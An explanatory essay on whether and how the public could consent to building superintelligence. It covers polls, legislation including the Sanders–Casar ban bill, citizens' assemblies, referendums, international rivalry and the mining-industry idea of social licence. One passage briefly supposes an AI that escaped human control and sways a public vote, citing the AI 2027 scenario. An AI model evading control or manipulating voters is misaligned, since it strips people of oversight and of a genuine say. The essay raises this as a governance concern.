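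The declaration repeats both conditions for superintelligence and extends the idea of consent to AI's effects on work, society and civic life. It says decisions about these effects "require democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". Under that wording, a president's executive order approving a developer's plans would not count as consent. The declaration also rules out systems that can improve themselves autonomously. That restriction could affect developers well before superintelligence, because they already use AI to speed up their research.

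Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Members of unions and churches already meet and raise money together, so they are better placed than online signatories to turn an opinion on a low-priority issue into pressure on officials.

In the accompanying poll, likely voters chose human control with strong oversight over fast, lightly regulated development by eight to one. This adds little, because the second option was worded in a way that few people would choose. The declaration was also drafted in a closed meeting of ninety invited people, who are no more representative of the public than the staff who write a developer's rules for its model, although the declaration, unlike those rules, is not binding.

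### A bill with no expiry date

No developer has stopped for lack of public consent. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed capability limits that resemble the Statement's first condition, but they proposed nothing like the second.

Legislators have gone further. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that British legislators were also seeking a ban.

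It is hard to tell how much the Statement contributed. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shows that Sanders had spoken at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington eight days before, so he was in contact with the movement. But the agent break-ins had given him enough reason to act. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress and will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

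A permanent ban is not necessarily stricter than a conditional one, because a later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote. The bill would therefore leave the question of consent to elected politicians. The Statement does not specify who would decide whether the public had agreed.

### Four ways to ask the public

| Method | Who answers | Nearest example on AI | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | A sample, usually without preparation | The institute's survey of 2,000 adults | None |
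| Vote in a legislature | Elected members | The state laws of New York and California | Binding within the state |
| Citizens' assembly | Randomly chosen people who study the subject first | A European panel of about 150 people | Advisory |
| Referendum | Everyone who turns out to vote | Local votes on data centres in November 2026 | Usually binding in one place |

A poll is cheap and easy to repeat, but its sponsor chooses the wording of the questions and respondents give up nothing by answering. A legislature can make binding decisions and weigh AI against jobs and defence, but nobody elected its members mainly for their views on superintelligence.

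Citizens' assemblies give people time to learn and to change their minds. A European Commission panel brought together randomly selected people from all 27 member states for three sessions over three months. They made 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. But AI was one of many subjects, and the Commission promised only that the recommendations would inform its work.

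*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists similar exercises in Utah and in Snohomish County, Washington, and others that Meta and Anthropic have run. Rose describes them as ways to feed the public's views into policy or product design, and none gave participants the power to stop a model.

Rose thinks such exercises can also rebuild trust, and cites Taiwan, where trust in the government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 as it adopted new digital methods of consultation. Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and handled the first year of the pandemic unusually well, so the rise can't be due to the consultations alone.

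Frazier proposes an assembly with more power. A council of 100 randomly chosen citizens would train for three months and then serve for two years. It would choose three of the documents that set out a model's values, and a developer would have to train its model on one of those three to win federal contracts. Frazier expects few companies to give up such lucrative business, though Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms suggests otherwise. The council would decide only how a model should behave, not whether anyone should build it.

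A body this small could also misrepresent the public by chance. If 55 per cent of the public would support a proposal after studying it, there is still about a 13 per cent chance that most members of a random council of 100 would oppose it. An assembly is better suited to finding out what informed people care about than to deciding a close question for everyone.

A referendum has the clearest claim to represent the public, and it can stop a technology outright. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against starting up a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, which never opened. But the outcome also depends on the voting rules. Under a simple majority rule, an equally narrow vote in favour would have opened the plant, although 50.5 per cent is hardly strong buy-in.

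The US Constitution does not provide for a national referendum. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, lets citizens put laws on the ballot, but a company could move its training to another state.

Facebook probably came closest to a worldwide vote on a technology company's rules. From 2009 it let users vote on some policies, but the result was binding only if 30 per cent of them took part. In December 2012 about 668,000 of roughly a billion users voted, and nearly nine in ten opposed the proposed changes. Facebook adopted the changes anyway, including one that ended the votes. Frazier blames low turnout for the failure, but the company had also set a threshold that few worldwide elections of any kind could meet.

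A government would have to decide how long consent lasts, whichever method it chose. People can withdraw a social licence, and opinion can change quickly, as it did on data centres in Wisconsin. A developer can't start and stop a long training run with every poll, yet consent given once might be out of date by the time the system was ready.

Early consent matters more for superintelligence because the public might be unable to withdraw it later. Local officials can close a mine that loses its licence, but a vote against an AI system that had escaped human control would achieve nothing. The system could also influence the vote, as OpenBrain's model may do in AI 2027.

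### Benefits, a say or an election

People who accept that AI needs a social licence disagree about how a company earns one. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in January 2026 that the industry would lose the public's permission to use scarce energy unless AI visibly improved things such as health and education.

The institute's survey gives some reason to doubt that benefits are enough to win public consent. Two-thirds of respondents thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI, but almost as many were not convinced that it should be built. Respondents had not yet experienced these benefits, though, and an actual cure for a common cancer might persuade more people than the promise of one.

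Others argue that the licence depends on giving communities a share in decisions. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes communities that companies consult but rarely heed: "information is gathered, but power is not shared." It judges consultation by whether the outcome changes. It recommends community benefit agreements, which are enforceable contracts between a developer and local people, but concedes that they work only where a community has the capacity and leverage to bargain. Loudoun County had both when it faced Amazon, while Saline Township had much less.

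A third position is that elections and the law already supply any consent a company needs. Nobody held a referendum on the car or the internet, and voters can replace a government that regulates AI badly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, comes near this view. In an interview with Wiblin, he says government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the people's impulses.

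This works for harms that society can correct, as California did after the Cruise accident, but it works badly if the first serious failure is irreversible, which the Statement's signatories fear. An election also combines hundreds of issues in one choice, so a majority can want a slowdown and still elect a president who opposes it.

Customers can't consent for the rest of the public either. Someone who subscribes to ChatGPT accepts its risks for themselves, but not for a neighbour who has never used it. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* goes too far when it says that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public anything. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a model should follow, though not whether the company should build more powerful ones.

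### Would a rival wait?

If American voters refused consent, China might build superintelligence first. The United States would then have given up its lead without protecting anyone. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball therefore argued that only a global organization with essentially unchecked power could enforce a prohibition on superintelligence, and that this organization could be worse than the danger the prohibition was meant to prevent.

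Defenders of the Statement replied that a shared goal can come before a plan. Tegmark pointed out that people called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to implement. He is right about that, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, while a government might hide a training run among ordinary data centre work. But thezvi notes that the alternative was to build superintelligence soon after it became possible, which also needs a defence.

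The Sanders bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls against foreign projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Chip controls could delay a competitor, but probably not for as long as it might take to reach a scientific consensus.

The American public has not resolved this conflict either. In Gallup's research, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but most people also wanted safety rules even if they slowed development. These answers are compatible while America leads. If China were about to overtake it, some people would have to give up one or the other, and a poll taken in advance cannot show which they would give up.

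One of thezvi's readers objected that no technology, from fire to the mobile phone, has ever met the Statement's conditions, so the prohibition would never end. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, answers this kind of criticism by saying that developers themselves think their technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Tegmark compares the proposal to the approval of new medicines. This supports the condition on safety but not the one on buy-in, because the public doesn't vote on medicines, and an agency created by legislators judges the evidence.

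### The mining critique

In 2013 the mining researchers John Owen and Deanna Kemp published *Social licence and mining*, an influential critique of how companies use the term "social licence". They argued that the industry had adopted the term in response to opposition and used it to protect its projects. A company that takes this approach will look for the least it can do to keep protesters quiet, and may treat their silence as consent without ever sharing a decision with them.

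Some talk about AI fits their description. *Technology companies need to do more to build their social licence* (2026), a guest article for the British trade association techUK, accepts that public consent should matter in a democracy and calls for stronger safeguards. But much of its advice is about explaining AI's benefits more vividly, and it assumes that AI will be part of people's lives whether or not anyone has consulted them. Kokotajlo recalls hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let it be built.

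The reply is that even a cynical company has to make concessions when people can harm its business. The pulp mill that paid to control its smells may have wanted only to placate its neighbours, but their air still improved. Opponents can also use the idea of a licence to demand concessions that the law doesn't require. This defence depends on opponents having leverage, so it is convincing for a data centre that needs a county's approval, but much less so for a model that nobody outside the company can block.

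### A mine has neighbours

A mining company can usually list the people whose consent it needs. They live near the mine, drink from the same river and use the same roads. If they block those roads, the company can't move the ore. If the two sides agree, the company can compensate most of the people who bear the risk.

Nobody can draw up such a list for a model that people use in almost every country. IHRB would include data workers, users and anyone exposed to the wider effects on society, which for superintelligence means everyone alive. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even their unanimous consent would leave the other 96 per cent unasked. Most of those people have no vote, court or planning board with power over an American developer.

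A forum post, *The perpetual technological cage*, warns that the United States and China might build superintelligence and then forbid everyone else from building it, by force if necessary. People in other countries could then live permanently under a decision they had no part in. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* campaigns to include community assemblies and global citizen deliberation in international AI governance. That would let some of these people give their views, but only governments could make the result binding.

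Refusing superintelligence is also harder to enforce than refusing a mine. A village that refuses a mine keeps its river clean even if another village accepts one, but a country that refuses superintelligence would still face the consequences if another country built it. Without a treaty, one country willing to build it could override the refusal of all the others. If five countries could build it, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is about 59 per cent (0.9⁵).
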